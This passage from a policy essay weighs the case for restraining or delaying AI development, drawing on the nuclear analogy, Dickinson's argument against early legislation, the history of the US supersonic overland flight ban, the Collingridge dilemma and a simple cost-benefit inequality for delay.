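Hatz accepts that AI differs from nuclear technology in important ways. Private companies lead AI development, software is hard to detect, progress is fast, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Chips, unlike fissile material, give off no radiation, and nothing in nuclear history corresponds to publishing a model's weights. Hatz argues that the analogy is still valuable because it supplies concepts, shows mistakes to avoid and widens the range of policies that people will consider.

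This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't support the argument from precedent, which requires the two technologies to be alike. A bold proposal can widen the debate and still fail, as Baruch's did. The parallel between nuclear technology and AI is closer for domestic safety rules. Nuclear regulators make operators show that certain risks stay below a set level, and a government could require the same of AI developers without first reaching an agreement with a rival country.

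### The case against early legislation

Restraining AI might be feasible and still be a mistake. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that legislators rarely know enough to write good rules for a new technology. He takes the argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who observed that useful knowledge is scattered among many people and that some of it does not exist until they have to make a choice. Dickinson compares AI with alcohol. After at least a century of interest, researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, so legislators have little hope of judging the effects of generative AI and risk writing their guesses into law.

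Hayek's point about local knowledge is most persuasive against detailed rules about how people use a product. Congress would need less of that knowledge to forbid a few enormous training runs, although it would still be guessing about the benefits lost.

Dickinson's second worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. In 2018 California legislators rushed through a privacy law to head off a stricter ballot measure, relying partly on wording from industry lobbyists. The law gave people new rights, but large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. For frontier AI, capture seems more likely to produce weak licensing than a halt, since a halt would hurt the largest developers most. But a halt could also protect their lead if it let companies keep their existing models and forbade anyone to train better ones.

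Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to punish hackers, when few people used computers. Ten years later it extended the law to practically every computer on the internet. On a broad reading, an employee who checked social media at work against company policy could be committing a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. The example supports careful drafting at least as much as it supports waiting to legislate, because much of the trouble came from vague wording whose scope Congress had widened.

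Officials who enforce such rules may be too cautious. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the public blames the agency, but hardly anyone notices the patients who die while a good drug awaits approval. An AI regulator with the power to refuse permission would have the same reason to refuse too often, and the benefits of a model that nobody trained would be even harder to see.

### Supersonic flight over land

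The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land is a good test of whether rules outlast their reasons, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposed it in 1973 and the government is now trying to remove it. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people below hear as a sonic boom. President Kennedy committed the country to building a supersonic airliner in 1963. The physicist William Shurcliff started a campaign against the project in 1967, and Congress ended its funding in 1971, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*

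The FAA's 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land made sense at the time. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA's proposal to replace the ban, explains that researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and that the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was limited. The FAA therefore restricted speed as a proxy for noise. It said even then that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it kept the power to authorise test flights to demonstrate this.

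At the right height and speed, and in suitable weather, an aircraft can fly faster than sound without its boom reaching the ground, because the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards. NASA measured this effect in 2012, and the company Boom Supersonic demonstrated it with its own aircraft in February 2025. Speed was no longer a reliable guide to noise, but the US ban on civil supersonic flight over land still applied to flights that nobody below would hear as a boom. The FAA had proposed noise rules for supersonic aircraft in 1990 and 2020 but finished neither set, and those rules covered take-off and landing, not the ban.

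On 6 June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days (Federal Register, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, 2025). The deadline was 3 December, but the agency did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*). The proposed rule would allow flights whose sonic boom puts no more than 0.11 pounds of pressure on each square foot of ground, compared with roughly 2 pounds for Concorde. The FAA also has to write rules for take-off and landing, and aims to finish all the rules by mid-2027 (Free Times, *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would require a similar change.

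This history supports Dickinson on how long rules last. The FAA foresaw the circumstances in which the ban would become unnecessary, yet it took a presidential order to start the repeal, which will take about two years if it stays on schedule. The history is weaker evidence that the ban did much damage. Congress had ended the American airliner programme before the ban existed, and only two airlines bought Concorde even though it could fly at full speed over the oceans. According to Popular Science, supersonic flight still has the same economic and environmental drawbacks as before.

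Popular Science objects that the FAA proposed lifting the ban before anyone had tested how communities respond to the new technology, and National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that environmental and noise groups are preparing to oppose the rule. The strict limit answers part of this objection because it would still forbid the softened booms that NASA is studying with its X-59 aircraft.

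The FAA can now regulate sonic booms directly because engineers can measure them and predict where they will reach the ground. AI regulators are closer to where the FAA was in 1973, except that their proxy is training compute instead of speed. A compute limit would need scheduled reviews from the start, like those the 2025 order requires for the permanent supersonic noise standard.

### The Collingridge dilemma and irreversible harm

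David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. When a British royal commission studied the motor car in 1906, for example, one of its main concerns was dust from untarred roads. It could hardly have written good rules about leaded petrol or suburban traffic. By the time governments took on those problems, cities had been built around cars.

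Dickinson emphasises how little early legislators know, while Barnett's *The Closing Window* emphasises how hard it becomes to act later. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. For most technologies this advice supports waiting, because courts and legislatures can learn from accidents.

The same advice supports early action if the first serious mistake could be permanent. The main reply to Dickinson is that no court or legislature could correct a loss of control that killed everyone, but a government can repeal a mistaken ban, even if that takes fifty years.

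A simple comparison shows what the reply requires. Let *D* be the cost of delaying AI and *L* the loss from an irreversible catastrophe. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without the delay and *q* the chance with it. Delay is worthwhile if

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *D*

Suppose, for illustration, that the delay would forfeit a tenth of AI's total benefits and that a catastrophe would do harm equal to ten times the total benefits. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point.

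The size of the possible catastrophe is therefore not enough to justify a delay. If developers would face the same danger afterwards, *p* equals *q* and the delay has drawbacks and no benefit. If a less careful country took the lead in the meantime, *q* could be higher than *p*. The biologists who paused in 1974 used the time to work out how to contain altered organisms. Supporters of an AI halt likewise need to explain what researchers and governments would do with the time, and why it would make the next models safer.

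Restraint can also do permanent harm, such as deaths from diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Maas notes that many philosophers who care most about the distant future want people to build advanced AI eventually, partly because it might help humanity survive other catastrophes. These losses belong in *D*, and they grow the longer a halt lasts, so they count more against a permanent ban than against a delay of a few years.
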